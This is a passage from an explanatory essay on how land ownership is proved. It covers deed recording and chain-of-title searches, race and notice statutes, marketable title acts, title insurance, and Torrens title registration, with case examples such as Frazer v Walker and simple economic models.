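2. Look up Connell in the same index to find who sold to him, and continue back to the government's first grant or as far as local practice requires.
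3. Look up each owner in the grantor index for the period when they owned the house, to see whether they mortgaged it, gave a neighbour rights over it or sold it to somebody else.
4. Read the documents.

A buyer searching the records stops looking under each owner's name once that owner's sale appears. Otherwise the search would have to cover the rest of every former owner's life. In an Indiana case, Connell sold his property to Holmes and, on the same day, signed an agreement giving his neighbours, the Stratmans, a permanent right to use his part of a shared driveway. The county recorded the deed to Holmes at 2:24 p.m. and the driveway agreement at 2:25. When the Stratmans later sued Hartig, a subsequent owner, for blocking the driveway, the Court of Appeals held that the agreement did not bind him, because a searcher would have stopped looking under Connell's name after finding the deed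 to Holmes.

### What a careful search can miss

The Stratmans' agreement was genuine and on file, but it was outside the chain of title that a buyer would trace. A whole deed can also fall outside the chain. In 1909 the Minneapolis school board bought a vacant lot from two dealers, and it recorded its deed in January 1910. The dealers had not yet recorded their own deed from the previous owner, Carrie Hoerger, so the board held what lawyers call a wild deed, a deed from people the record had never shown as owners.

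Hoerger had also sold the lot to L. A. Hughes for $25, and Hughes recorded in December 1910, five days before the dealers did. The Minnesota Supreme Court ruled for him in *Board of Education v. Hughes* (1912). A search under Hoerger's name would not have led him to the board's deed. The board, on the other hand, could have discovered before paying that its sellers had no recorded title. (Hughes had paid in 1906, but his deed left a blank for the buyer's name. The court counted him as the later buyer because he filled in the blank only after Hoerger had sold to the dealers.)

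A misspelling can also hide a claim. In a 1988 Ohio case, a company had won a judgment for $3,331.76 against Michael Bolan, which gave it a claim on his land. The county's docket book listed him as "Bolen". The court protected the people who had since bought the land, saying that making searchers check every name that sounds alike would require them to be "poets, phonetic linguists, or multilingual specialists". Florida puts more of this risk on the searcher. A document there counts as recorded once the clerk has numbered it, even if the clerk indexes it under the wrong name.

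Some facts that affect ownership are never recorded. When a homeowner dies without a will, the law may pass the house to four children while the record still shows the dead parent as owner. A buyer who deals with only one of the children gets at most that child's share. After Hurricane Katrina, about 20,000 Louisiana homeowners who applied for federal housing assistance, an estimated 15% of applicants, lacked clear record title. Many lived in the poorer neighbourhoods of New Orleans, and their lack of clear title was one reason they received less help than people in richer ones.

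A trespasser who has become the owner through adverse possession leaves no document either, as the buyer next to Pui Ho's fence discovered. A forged deed may be on file in the right place, with a signature that looks genuine.

### When an owner sells the same land twice

Suppose O sells a field to A, who does not record the deed. O then sells the same field to B. Under nemo dat, B gets nothing. American recording statutes change this result for some buyers in three ways.

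- Under a **race statute**, whoever records first wins, whatever they knew.
- Under a **notice statute**, B wins by paying value without notice of A's deed, even if A later records before B does.
- Under a **race-notice statute**, B must have paid value without notice and must also record before A.

| Did B know about A when buying? | Who records first? | Race | Notice | Race-notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
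| No | B | B | B | B |
| No | A, after B has bought | A | B | A |
| Yes | B | B | A | A |
| Yes | A, after B has bought | A | A | A |

If A had recorded before B bought, A would win under all three, because A would be first to record and B would have constructive notice. B also has to be a real purchaser. In a 1936 New York case, a nephew whose deed said he had given "One Dollar and other good and valuable consideration" for a farm did not qualify.

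The rule in the second row of the table decided a Florida dispute between two lenders. Gene and Ann Burkes mortgaged a property to Olympus for $90,000 in August 2004, and again to Argent for $65,000 in December. Argent didn't know about the earlier loan, because Olympus did not record its mortgage until January 5, 2005. Argent recorded on January 31. The trial judge thought Florida had a race-notice statute and gave the Olympus mortgage priority. The appeals court reversed in 2010, holding that Florida has a notice statute, so Argent's mortgage had priority.

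A race statute comes closest to making ownership a fact that anyone can look up, because a court needs only to compare two time stamps. North Carolina still has one. But a race statute also lets B hear about A's purchase, pay O anyway and win by recording first. The law professor Carol Rose, in an essay that Open Casebook reprints, describes how judges and legislatures found this intolerable. The early colonial statutes read like race statutes, but only a handful of states now apply the race rule strictly. In the others, courts also consider what the later buyer knew or should have known, which may depend on much more than the public record. Rose recalls a buyer who lost because he or she hadn't asked whose manure somebody had been shovelling onto the land.

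All three kinds of statute protect a buyer only against dealings that somebody failed to record properly. If a stranger forges O's signature on a deed to B, B doesn't get title, even if B records first and doesn't know about the forgery, because O never sold the property.

### Possession and public filing as rival signals

The manure mattered because people infer ownership from what they see on the land. They are usually right, but someone can exploit the habit, as the English farmer Pierce did in *Twyne's Case* (1601). Pierce owed £400 to Twyne and £200 to another creditor, who sued. While that suit was pending, Pierce secretly transferred his sheep to Twyne to settle the larger debt, but he kept possession of them and went on marking and shearing them. When the sheriff came to collect the sheep for the other creditor, Twyne's side resisted, saying that Twyne had bought them.

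The Court of Star Chamber held that the transfer was a fraud, citing six signs that included its secrecy, its timing and Pierce's continued possession of the sheep. *A Question of Title* (Miceli, Munneke and colleagues, 2008) simplifies the ruling slightly, summarising it as treating Pierce's possession as evidence that ownership had not changed hands. His possession made the secrecy dangerous, because anyone who saw him shearing the sheep would have thought he still owned them and might have lent him money on that basis.

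The law professors Douglas Baird and Thomas Jackson use the case in their work on how the law should deal with such false appearances. *Information, Uncertainty, and the Transfer of Property* (Baird and Jackson 1984) starts from the point that most people get their property from somebody else, however private property began. A buyer or lender therefore needs some sign that the other party owns the thing, such as possession or an entry in a public file.

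Possession is very easy to check, but it can show only one person's right at a time. If lenders could rely only on possession, a farmer borrowing against his sheep would have to hand them over until he repaid the loan, and he couldn't shear them in the meantime. If the loan is recorded in a public file, he can keep the sheep and everyone else can find out about the loan. Jackson and Baird (1983) explain in *Possession and Ownership* that the Uniform Commercial Code normally requires a secured lender either to take possession of the property or to file a public notice, and gives priority to whoever does so first. A lender who finds the sheep in the farmer's barn and nothing in the file can lend with much less fear of a hidden claim like Twyne's, and can charge less interest.

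The ancient Athenians combined the two signals. Arruñada describes the stone slabs they placed on mortgaged land, often carved with the creditor's name and the amount of the debt. The borrower could keep farming, and anyone who visited the field could see that somebody had lent against it. Slabs worked well among neighbours who could watch them, but a file is more useful to a lender in another city.

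A file costs money to keep and search, so it makes more sense for land and factory machinery than for books. It also contains only what people have chosen to put in it, as the Empire State Building deed demonstrates. American buyers of land must check both the file and who possesses the land. This is expensive, but the file is unlikely to show a trespasser's fence, and a visit to the land is unlikely to reveal a distant lender's mortgage.

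### How far back should a buyer search?

According to Epperson's *Oklahoma Title Examination Standards*, examiners in Oklahoma usually build the chain of title from the government's original grant to the present. Alabama has no required minimum search period, but Virtual Underwriter's *Search Requirements*, a guide for title insurers, gives 30 years as the customary minimum there when the policy protects a lender.

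A shorter search may be more sensible than a full one. In *Optimal Title Search*, Baker, Miceli and colleagues (2002) treat a search as a series of decisions about whether going one step further back in time is worth the cost, which rises because older records are in worse condition. They conclude that searching the whole record is generally not optimal, so a buyer who searches the optimal amount still can't be certain of the title.

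Some invented figures show why. Suppose a house is worth $320,000 and each past transfer has a 1% chance of a flaw. If the latest transfer is flawed, there is a 50% chance that somebody will eventually use the flaw to take the house. That chance halves with each transfer further back, as claimants die or run out of time. Checking the latest transfer costs $100, checking the one before it costs $120, and the cost keeps rising by $20 per transfer. A buyer who finds a flaw walks away without loss.

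| Transfer, counting back | Expected loss avoided | Cost of checking | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,600 | $100 | Yes |
| 2 | $800 | $120 | Yes |
| 3 | $400 | $140 | Yes |
| 4 | $200 | $160 | Yes |
| 5 | $100 | $180 | No |
| 6 | $50 | $200 | No |

The buyer should stop checking after four transfers. The older transfers carry a total expected loss of about $200, and removing the first $100 or so of that would cost $180. Even if the house were worth twice as much, only one more transfer would be worth checking.

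Baker and colleagues tested their model on the state statutes and professional guidelines that limit how far back a title search must go. The limits differed between states as the model predicted. This suggests that the limits reflect the costs and risks of searching, although lawyers in one state may also have copied a neighboring state's limit.

If a buyer stops searching early, older flaws can still defeat the title. Searches also get harder with time. Rose points out that because recording is useful, people record more and more kinds of claim, and few are ever removed. Many states have responded by cancelling old claims instead of leaving each buyer to take the risk.

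### Cutting off claims older than forty years

Marketable title acts limit how far back an owner must trace title. The Ohio Revised Code's *Marketable title definitions* defines the "root of title" as the most recent document recorded at least forty years ago that purports to create the interest the present owner claims. If the deeds to a house date from 1970, 1978, 1984 and 1992, the root in December 2026 is the 1984 deed. An owner with an unbroken recorded chain from the root holds the land free of claims that depend on anything earlier. Ohio's *Interests prior to effective date of root of title* declares such claims "null and void", subject to some exceptions.

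If a house changes hands every eight years, a forty-year window contains five transfers. With a 1% chance of a flaw in each, the chance that all five are sound is

0.99^5 ≈ 0.951,

or about 95%. A chain going back to 1812, as Louisiana used to demand, would contain about 27 transfers and be flawless only about 76% of the time. The root is often a little more than forty years old, and defects in the root itself can survive, so a stricter count of six transfers gives 94%.

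Claims that fall outside the window may be valid. Mathew Marshall owned two-thirds of a company that held a large tract of land in South Florida. When he died in December 1923, his widow, Louise, did not know about the company, and she left the state within a month. Frank Terry then forged her signature on an application to administer the estate, wrote false minutes dissolving the company, and prepared a deed transferring its land to himself and others. The land passed through two property companies and a forced sale, and in 1931 Hollywood, Inc. recorded a deed to the two-thirds that remained unsold. Louise died in 1945 without learning of any of this. Mathew's brother uncovered the fraud in November 1966 and sued the following year.

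The brother argued that under ordinary recording law a forged deed is void however long it has been on file, but the Supreme Court of Florida ruled against him in *Marshall v. Hollywood, Inc.* (1970). Florida's act had a thirty-year window, and Terry's forgery was older than the root of title, so the act extinguished the estate's claim. The court did not decide whether the act was constitutional, because the brother had not raised the question in his complaint.

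A marketable title act goes further than the other devices because it doesn't pause for children, as many limitation periods do, or require anybody to use the land, as adverse possession does. The brother had dropped his claims against people who had built on their plots, leaving only undeveloped land in dispute. An old owner who visited that land might have seen nobody to sue, but thirty years of paperwork were still enough to defeat the estate.

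Owners can save an old claim by recording a notice of it. Ohio's *Preservation of interest in land* gives them forty years from the date of the root of title, and makes no exception for owners who don't know about their claim. A railway company with a list of its old rights can meet that deadline, but Louise Marshall could hardly have recorded a claim she had never heard of. The act protects buyers well, but it puts the loss on people whose claims a successful fraud has hidden from them.

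An owner who still lives on the land is much safer. In Ohio, forty years of continuous possession by the same recorded owner, with no recorded dealings in that time, has the same effect as recording a notice. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 13*, nobody has a marketable title to land that someone else holds in hostile possession. Without rules like these, a family that had farmed the same land for fifty years could lose it to a stranger with an old fake deed.

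Legislatures have made many other exceptions. Ohio's *Certain rights not barred or extinguished* protects coal rights, government interests and rights of way that are visibly in use. It also protects rights to pipes and cables, even buried ones, so a buyer may still have to respect a sewer agreement that is older than the root. Private restrictions on land have less protection. Babst Calland's *Sixth District Court of Appeals Analyzes Date Marketability Determined* reports a 2019 ruling that freed a plot in an Ohio housing development from its building restrictions because no document in the plot's chain of title had identified them for more than forty years.

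Michigan has repeatedly postponed its deadline for preserving old claims. Its act dates from 1945 and uses a window of forty years, or twenty for mineral rights. Pollock (2025), in *Major Amendments to Michigan's Marketable Record Title Act*, explains that a law signed in September 2025 extends the deadline to September 29, 2027, and exempts a broad range of easements and restrictions. Each extension protects people who would have lost a right through an oversight, but it also prolongs the need for buyers to search further back, which is the problem the act was meant to solve.

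### Insuring what is left

Even with a perfect cut-off, about 5% of the chains in the example contain a flaw within the last forty years. Ohio's act does not clear those flaws or any adverse possession that has continued since the root. A buyer can pay a title insurer to take on much of this risk.

A title insurer searches the record, lists the problems it finds, and promises to pay if certain other problems turn up. It mostly covers past mistakes. The American Land Title Association's *ALTA Owner's Policy of Title Insurance* (2021), the standard American form, insures the title as it stands on the date of the policy. The matching policy for lenders, set out in CTIC's *ALTA Policy Comparisons*, expressly covers defects caused by forgery, fraud and duress, which a search of the indexes is unlikely to reveal. Mortgage lenders typically make borrowers buy cover for at least the amount of the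 loan.

Miceli and colleagues give a simple formula for the price. In their model, a rightful claimant who appears gets the land back but must pay the current owner for any buildings added since. A premium that exactly covers the expected loss is then

π = θ(R − T − I),

where θ is the chance of a successful claim, R is the value of the property's future returns, T is the expected cost of transferring it in future, and I is the value of the buildings. If R − T is $320,000, the buildings are worth $200,000 and the chance of a claim is 0.5%, the premium is $600. An actual insurer also has to recover the cost of the search and its other expenses.

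Insurance does not change who owns the land. If Louise Marshall had discovered the fraud in 1925 and won, the estate would have got its land back and an insurer would have paid the buyers. A property rule thus protects the original owner, while the innocent buyer gets money from the insurer without having to track down Frank Terry. This works better for a buyer who wanted an investment than for a family that wanted to stay in its home.

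A standard policy can also exclude the problems that a records search is least likely to find. The State Bar of Michigan says the usual exceptions include the rights of people in possession and anything an accurate survey would show. A buyer with such a policy who doesn't check where the fence stands may get nothing from the insurer for the strip on the other side. A homeowner's policy, which covers more, typically costs about 10% extra. Both owner's and lender's policies also have a maximum payment. If a family insures its house for $320,000 and loses it twenty years later, when it is worth $600,000, a policy with a fixed limit will pay no more than $320,000.

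## What changes when the register itself confers ownership?

Under title registration, the entry in the public register makes the person it names the owner, even if an earlier deed was defective. A family facing an old claim can therefore usually keep its house, which most families would prefer to an insurance payment for losing it. Prussia had a register of this kind in 1783 and Austria in 1794, according to Arruñada. The best-known version is the Torrens system, which began in South Australia in 1858 and is named after Robert Richard Torrens, the politician who introduced the bill.

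### A colony with lost deeds

South Australia had about 70,000 land titles little more than twenty years after it was founded. *Delenda Est Carthago!* (Croucher 2008) cites an estimate that the documents for three-quarters of them had probably gone missing. One developer had sold plots from a map that had north and south reversed.

Torrens objected above all to having to prove the same title again and again. He compared land to a gold nugget that each new buyer has to weigh and test, chopping off a piece every time. People accept a coin stamped by the Mint without testing it, and he wanted them to accept registered title in the same way.

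Torrens also told stories of ruined buyers. In one, an Indian court sold a bankrupt's land in the colony. Buyers built houses worth £5,000 on a part that had been worth £150. People built a bishop's palace, a chapel, a schoolhouse and some good houses, together worth at least £7,000, on other parts in Adelaide that had been worth at most £1,500. The colony's Supreme Court then found that the bankrupt's heir owned everything. By his reckoning, the heir recovered land worth about £1,600 and gained other people's buildings worth at least £12,000.

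The heir had a good historical claim to the land but not to the chapel. Requiring the heir to pay for the buildings would have removed most of the injustice and left the land with its rightful owner. Torrens preferred to bar such claims altogether, which would also save every later buyer from having to search the history of the title.

### Getting onto the register

The Real Property Act took effect on 2 July 1858, with Torrens himself as registrar. Land the Crown granted from then on went straight onto the register. Owners of land granted earlier could apply to register it, but officials examined their titles first. Croucher quotes the historian Douglas Pike, who noted that officials rejected many applications. Officials therefore still had to investigate the history of land granted earlier, but only once, before registering it.

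The registry kept a page for each plot and gave the owner a duplicate, the certificate of title. Under section 33 of the act, every entry was "conclusive" except in cases of fraud or error. A seller and buyer still signed a transfer, but the buyer became the owner only when the registrar entered it.

The registrar also had to check each transfer. Arruñada's account of registration explains why this matters. A sale needs the agreement of the seller and the buyer, but it can also affect other people with rights in the land, such as a mortgage lender or a neighbour with a right of way. Unless they consent, their rights survive the sale, and the buyer gets less than the seller promised. Under deed recording, buyers can collect these consents in advance or take the risk. Under registration, they have to collect them before the transfer takes effect:

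1. The parties bring their documents to the registry, which notes the time. This fixes their place in the queue.
2. The registrar works out whose rights the transfer would damage and whether those people have agreed to it.
3. If somebody's consent is missing, the registrar refuses the transfer. The parties must get the consent or change their deal.
4. Otherwise the registrar enters the new right beside any that survive, and deletes those that have ended. The entry counts from the time in step 1.

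Suppose a house has a mortgage and the buyer wants it free of debt. A recording office would file the deed and leave the buyer to find out about the mortgage. A registrar would require the lender's signed release before registering the buyer as owner free of the mortgage.

These checks are easier if the law allows only a short list of rights in land, because the registrar can then see more quickly whom a transfer affects. Arruñada tested this on 42 jurisdictions and found that those with title registration recognised fewer kinds of registrable right. The count is rough because he assumed 40 kinds for countries that said people could file any right.

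### Mirror, curtain and insurance

Lawyers usually describe title registration by three principles, which Theodore Ruoff, an official at the Land Registry in London, set out in the 1950s.

- **Mirror:** the register shows every right that affects the land.
- **Curtain:** a buyer doesn't have to look behind the current entry at how earlier owners acquired the land.
- **Insurance:** people who lose a right because of the register receive compensation.

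The curtain principle does most to replace history with a present fact. The High Court of Australia has interpreted it generously for buyers. QLS Proctor's *Real property Torrens system* (2021) reports that buyers need to search only for the registered documents that the certificate of title mentions.

In the earlier example of a house that had changed hands 50 times, the chance that every transfer was sound was only about 61%. Under the strongest form of registration, an honest buyer who registers becomes the owner even if none of those transfers was sound. Arruñada and Garoupa (2004) point out in *The Choice of Titling System in Land* that registered owners in good faith are safe from old claims but now risk losing their land through a future registration mistake.

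### One forgery under three systems

O owns a house worth $300,000. A forger signs a transfer in O's name and sells the house to B, who pays the full price, suspects nothing and registers. The forger disappears. B may later sell the house for the same price to C, who is equally honest and also registers.

The outcome depends on when a registered title becomes indefeasible, meaning safe from claims that are not on the register. Under immediate indefeasibility, B is safe once registered. Under deferred indefeasibility, B can still lose the house to O, but C is safe.

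| | O finds out while B owns the house | O finds out after C has registered |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate indefeasibility | B keeps the house. The registry's fund pays O. | C keeps the house. The fund pays O. |
| Deferred indefeasibility | O gets the house back. B can sue the forger and, in some places, claim on the fund. | C keeps the house. The fund pays O. |
| Deed recording | O keeps the house. B can sue the forger or claim on title insurance. | O keeps the house. C can claim on title insurance, or sue B if B guaranteed the title. B can sue the forger. |

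Under deed recording, O wins no matter how many honest people have bought the house since, unless a time limit or a marketable title act cuts off the claim. This happened to Louise Marshall's estate in Florida. Under both forms of registration, O loses the house once C has registered. The two forms of registration differ only while B is still the owner.

### How the courts divided

In the 1880s a Mrs Messer went abroad and left her certificate of title with her solicitor, Cresswell. He forged a transfer of her land to "Hugh Cameron", a man he had invented, and then borrowed money from the McIntyres on a mortgage in Cameron's name. In *Gibbs v Messer* (1891) the Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for the Australian colonies, gave Mrs Messer the land back free of the mortgage. Lord Watson said the system was meant to save buyers "the trouble and expense of going behind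 the register". But the McIntyres had dealt with a forger using a made-up name, so they had relied on his honesty and not on the register. Teh (1974), in *Breskvar v. Wall*, traces the theory of deferred indefeasibility to this decision.

The Privy Council took the opposite view in *Frazer v Walker* (1967). Flora Frazer and her husband Alan owned a farm near Auckland. In 1961 she borrowed £3,000 from the Radomskis and forged Alan's signature on the mortgage. When she didn't repay them, they sold the farm at auction to Douglas Walker, who registered and then sued for possession. Alan asked for his ownership back. The Privy Council ruled for Walker, and held that the Radomskis' mortgage had also been safe from the moment they registered it, despite the forgery.

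Australia's High Court followed in *Breskvar v Wall* (1971). The Breskvars borrowed money from a man called Petrie and, as security, signed a transfer of their Brisbane land with the buyer's name left blank. A Queensland tax law made the transfer void because of the blank. Petrie dishonestly wrote in the name of his grandson, Wall, registered the transfer, and agreed to sell the land to a company called Alban. The Breskvars found out in time to stop Alban from registering, but still lost. The court held that registration had made Wall the owner even though the transfer was void. Chief Justice Barwick called the Torrens system "a system of title by registration". The Breskvars and Alban were left with competing unregistered claims, and Alban's prevailed because the Breskvars had given Petrie the means to cheat them.

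These are the leading authorities for immediate indefeasibility, but neither court needed that rule to decide who got the land. Walker was in C's position, so he would also have won under the deferred rule, as Croucher notes. Wall was tainted by Petrie's fraud and could have lost the land under either rule. Teh also complained that the Privy Council gave no policy reason for its choice. Even so, Arruñada describes immediate indefeasibility as firmly established in Australia.

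Ontario went the other way in *Lawrence v Maple Trust* (2007). One fraudster transferred a woman's home to another, who mortgaged it to Maple Trust. Law Times' *Ruling returns title on home to fraud victim* reports that the lender's lawyer wanted title to be valid as soon as somebody registered it, and warned that the opposing theory would halt property deals. The Court of Appeal chose deferred indefeasibility, and the owner got her home back. The reasoning, according to Gowling WLG's *Ontario court revisits priorities among multiple victims of mortgage fraud* (2017), is that somebody who deals directly with a fraudster has a chance to investigate and avoid the fraud, while the next buyer doesn't.

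### Where does B end and C begin?

The deferred rule protects a person only if an honest purchase came between them and the forgery, and it can be hard to say whether one did. A bank that lends B the money to buy the house looks like C, because it has dealt with B and not with the forger. *Indefeasibility of Title*, a commentary on *Frazer v Walker*, suggested that New Zealand's statute would protect such a lender even if the forged transfer and the mortgage were registered together. But an Ontario court ruled against such a lender after a Mr Meleknia bought a Mr Reviczky's property from a fraudster, borrowing most of the price from HSBC. The bank argued that it was one step removed from the fraud, but it lost its mortgage, according to Wise Law Blog (2008).

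A few minutes on the register can affect a claim to land. In *Essery v Essery*, an Alberta case that Teh discusses, a man transferred his land to Pike in breach of a law protecting wives, so the transfer was void. Pike had already sold the land to Sheen. The registry entered Pike as owner and replaced him with Sheen two minutes later. The wife's claim failed because the trial judge thought it mattered that Pike had held title, however briefly.

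In *Clements v Ellis* (1934), Clements bought land in Victoria that was mortgaged to Ellis. A go-between kept the money meant for Ellis, forged a release of the mortgage, and had the release and the sale registered at the same time. The High Court split two to two, so a lower court's decision to restore the mortgage stood, and Clements had to bear a debt he had paid to clear. If the forged release had been registered a day before the sale, he would probably have owned the land free of the mortgage.

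Lenders still litigate over forged mortgage releases. In 2008 Computershare lent an Ontario couple $280,801 against their house. The couple registered a false release of that mortgage and in 2011 borrowed $252,800 from CIBC, which thought the only other debt on the house was an $87,500 private mortgage that its loan would pay off. Another lender, Secure Capital, lent $32,000. The house later sold for $297,754, which was not enough to repay everyone. The first judge ruled that Computershare should be repaid first. Based on the original loan amounts, that would have left about $17,000 for the other two lenders. In 2016 an appeal court put CIBC first, which on the same basis left about $45,000 for Computershare and Secure Capital. Gowling WLG explains that the couple owned the house when they mortgaged it to CIBC, so that mortgage was not itself fraudulent and CIBC could rely on the register.

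### Should B or O have the house?

The best argument for the deferred rule is that B met the forger and O did not. B, or more often B's lawyer or lender, can ask for identification or call the owner. Alan Frazer could do very little about a signature his wife had forged, while the Radomskis could have insisted on seeing him sign. Under the deferred rule, B loses the house if the seller turns out to be an impostor, so B has a strong reason to check. The immediate rule weakens that reason by putting the loss on O and the fund.

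Teh argues against the deferred rule. Checking whether a seller is really the person on the register can be a heavy burden, and Torrens wanted land to change hands easily. The rule also ignores how long B has lived in the house. Unless a time limit has run out, B could lose it after fifteen years, while C would be safe from the first day.

The deferred rule seems better when O discovers the fraud quickly, since O is probably still attached to the house and B has hardly moved in. After many years, the immediate rule is often fairer. A law could let a court compare O's and B's situations, and New Zealand has moved in that direction since *Frazer v Walker*. Its Land Transfer Act 2017 keeps immediate indefeasibility as the normal rule, but allows a court to restore the earlier owner if it would be manifestly unjust to leave the new one on the register. This makes ownership less certain, because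 a court has to hear about both families' histories with the house.

### What can still defeat a registered owner?

Even under immediate indefeasibility, registered owners can lose to some claims that a search of the register would not have shown. Each of these exceptions lets a court examine a particular part of the past.

A registered owner who took part in the fraud gets no protection. Otherwise, a forger could register a stolen house in his own name and keep it. In *Frazer v Walker* the Privy Council noted that earlier cases had limited this exception to actual fraud by the registered owner or the owner's agent. The court therefore examines how the current owner got onto the register and can ignore what earlier owners did. Torrens statutes generally add that merely knowing about someone else's unregistered claim is not fraud, so they protect some buyers who would fail the ordinary test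 for a good-faith purchaser.

A registered owner's title can be secure for one share of a property but not for another. In an Australian case, Claude Cassegrain fraudulently transferred land from the family company to himself and his wife, Felicity, as joint owners, and later transferred his interest to her for a dollar. Felicity had taken no part in the fraud. Mondaq's *You may be the registered owner on the property title* reports that the High Court let her keep the half she had received directly from the company. It found that she held the other half in trust for the company, because that half had come through Claude and she had not really paid for it.

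Courts disagree about whether people who receive registered land as a gift deserve full protection. In *King v Smail* (1958), a husband in Victoria, Australia, gave his wife his half of their land and then made an arrangement with his creditors. The judge let the creditors' trustee challenge her title. Teh explains that the system exists to protect buyers from losing their money, and someone who paid nothing has none to lose. A Canadian judge had earlier objected that his province's statute did not distinguish between buyers and people who received gifts, and that courts shouldn't add that distinction.

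**Personal claims.** Registration doesn't release owners from their own promises and duties. If B agrees in writing to sell the house to D and then refuses, D can still go to court, even though D isn't on the register. The Privy Council confirmed in *Frazer v Walker* that such claims remain available, provided they have a recognised basis in law or equity. A court may then look into what the present owner agreed to or did, which the owner at least ought to know about. The exception needs limits, because immediate indefeasibility would give B little protection if O could sue simply on the ground that it seems unfair for B to keep a stolen house.

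Some rights bind a buyer without being registered. Croucher lists certain leases and rights of way that the registry has left out by mistake. In England, a buyer may also have to respect the rights of someone living in the house. Legislatures usually protect these rights because their holders would not think to register them, and because a visit to the land will often reveal them. Possession thus counts as evidence again, as it does for English squatters, although squatters must now apply to the registry, which writes to the owner. The *Cowichan Tribes* ruling in British Columbia raises the much larger question of whether Aboriginal title also survives registration.

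Zevenbergen argues in *Overselling the Mirror and Curtain Principles of Land Titling* that such rights leave the mirror very incomplete. He adds that buyers now want easy online access to earlier documents, so they are choosing to look behind the curtain. He is right about the mirror, since a buyer who reads only the register can miss a tenant with years left on a lease. But visiting the house to check for tenants is still much less work than tracing fifty transfers.

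Registry staff sometimes draw a boundary in the wrong place or enter one plot under two names. Torrens's act made an exception for error from the start, so officials can consult old surveys and deeds to find out what the entry should have been. But if they could correct every mistake at any time, no buyer could rely on an entry. In *Frazer v Walker* the Privy Council said that a court can order a correction only where the act already allows a claim against the registered owner, so Alan Frazer couldn't use this power to override Walker's title.

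A later sale can therefore make a mistake permanent. The law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley describes an Australian case in which the registry removed a right of way from the register before somebody bought the land. The neighbour could not get the right restored, because the buyer had acquired the land without it. In England, under the Land Registration Act 2002, the registry generally can't correct a mistake against a registered owner in possession without that owner's consent, unless the owner helped cause the mistake through fraud or carelessness, or leaving the mistake uncorrected would be unjust.

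### Turning a lost house into a money claim

When an honest owner loses a right through registration, the registry or a fund it runs normally pays compensation. Torrens included an assurance fund in his original scheme, and registries generally finance such funds from transaction fees. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, a property rule protected O's right to the house until the forged transfer, after which O has a claim to its value under a liability rule.

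Arruñada stresses that owners lose rights without their consent only when the system fails. This doesn't happen in an ordinary sale, so the property rule still governs nearly every transfer. He compares an owner whose land is on the register to someone who leaves goods with a dealer and loses them when the dealer sells them to an honest customer. The comparison helps explain the rule, but an owner of goods can choose the dealer, while a landowner usually has only one registry. Landowners therefore have a much stronger claim to prompt and full compensation.

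Owners who lose land through fraud or a mistake in the register do not always get compensation. Some older Torrens statutes made them pursue the wrongdoer before they could claim from the compensation fund. The payment can also be too low. If England's registry doesn't correct a mistake, it caps the payment for the lost land at the land's value when the mistake happened, plus interest. An owner whose £300,000 house has risen to £450,000 by the time the fraud is discovered may be unable to buy a similar one, and money can't replace a home where a family has lived for decades.

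Buyers can lose through registry mistakes too. When Ontario moved one plot from its old deeds system to title registration, staff wrongly included a right of way. Syvan, a development company, bought the plot for $325,000 in 2000, believing that the right came with it. Syvan's title insurer paid $129,801.36 to settle the company's claim, then applied to the province's fund to recover the money, according to the Government of Ontario.

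The fund also affects how carefully a registry should check. Ruoff thought that registries often demanded too much paperwork, since paying for an occasional mistake could cost less than burdening every transfer. Suppose a registry handles 100,000 transfers a year and an extra check costs $20 per transfer, or $2 million a year. If the check prevents five wrongful transfers of $300,000 homes, it saves the fund $1.5 million, which is $500,000 less than it costs. But owners may lose more than the fund pays them. If each of the five would have needed another $100,000 to feel no worse off, the check breaks even.

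A fund can pay for only so many mistakes. Arruñada and Garoupa argue that frequent failures bankrupt a registration system and eventually lead the government to abolish it, and they say this happened to Torrens registers in many American jurisdictions.

### Stopping impostors

Torrens's system relied on the owner's certificate as a safeguard, since a thief would need it to sell the land. This safeguard failed Mrs Messer because she had left the certificate with the man who robbed her. A certificate also can't show whether the person holding it is the owner, and couples such as the Frazers usually keep theirs where either can reach it.

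Ontario amended its Land Titles Act in 2006 so that registration alone would not make a fraudulent document effective. The amendment's reach therefore depends on what counts as a fraudulent document. In *Froom v Lafontaine* (2023), someone had obtained a mortgage by fraudulently taking over the authority to act for a company. Mondaq's *Court of Appeal holds mortgage not fraudulent despite misappropriated corporate authority* reports that the amendment did not cover this mortgage, so the lender kept it.

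Some Australian states, including Queensland and New South Wales, have kept immediate indefeasibility but require lenders to take reasonable steps to make sure that the person signing the mortgage is the registered owner. A lender that skips this step can lose its mortgage if the signature proves to be forged. Under this rule, the Radomskis would have had a good reason to ask Alan Frazer to sign in front of a witness. Banks do the checking, which they can do cheaply because they arrange thousands of mortgages, and home buyers keep the full protection of the register.

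Owners in England can also sign up for free email alerts from the registry when somebody applies to change the register for their property. They can also ask for a restriction, which prevents the registry from recording a sale or mortgage until a solicitor or other conveyancer has certified that the person who signed is the owner. Landlords and people living abroad have most reason to ask for one, because an impostor can show buyers around a house only when the owner is away. A restriction protects them better than an alert, because an alert doesn't block the transfer and the owner has to read the email and object in time.

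## Does registering title work better than recording deeds?

Title registration costs more to run than an archive of deeds, because officials have to check every transfer before it takes effect. It is worthwhile only if the safer titles it produces are worth more than the extra cost. Economists have tried to measure this, mostly with data from one American county that ran both systems side by side for almost a century.

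### What is a safer title worth?

Miceli and colleagues extend their model of title insurance to compare the price of the same building under each system. Under recording, a rightful claimant pays for the buildings and takes the property. Under registration, the claimant gets only the value of the bare land, from a public fund. Either way, the owner's premium or fee exactly covers the expected loss. The two prices are then

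V(recorded) = (1 − q)(R − T) + qI

V(registered) = (R − T + qI) / (1 + q),

where R (future returns), T (transfer costs) and I (buildings) mean the same as in the insurance formula, and q is the chance of a successful claim, written there as θ.

Suppose a property's returns, R, are 100, its buildings are worth 60, transfers cost nothing and the chance of a claim is 2%. The property is worth 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 60 = 99.20 under recording and 101.2 / 1.02, or about 99.22, under registration. On a property with returns of $1 million, registration adds only $157.

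Registration's whole advantage is the difference between what the owner pays for insurance under the two systems. It is small because the insured loss is almost the same. With recording, the loss is the full return on the land, 40, so the premium is 0.80. With registration, the fund pays the claimant the land's market price, which is slightly below 40 because buyers allow for the fee, so the fee is 0.78.

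A little algebra shows how easily higher transfer costs can cancel it. If transfers cost d more under registration, and T is their cost under recording, registration gives the higher price only when

d < q²(R − T − I).

Because q is squared, the gain nearly vanishes when claims are rare. The table uses the same $1 million property with buildings worth $600,000.

| Chance of a claim | Value if recorded | Value if registered | Extra transfer cost that cancels the gain |
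|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $992,000 | $992,157 | $160 |
| 10% | $960,000 | $963,636 | $4,000 |
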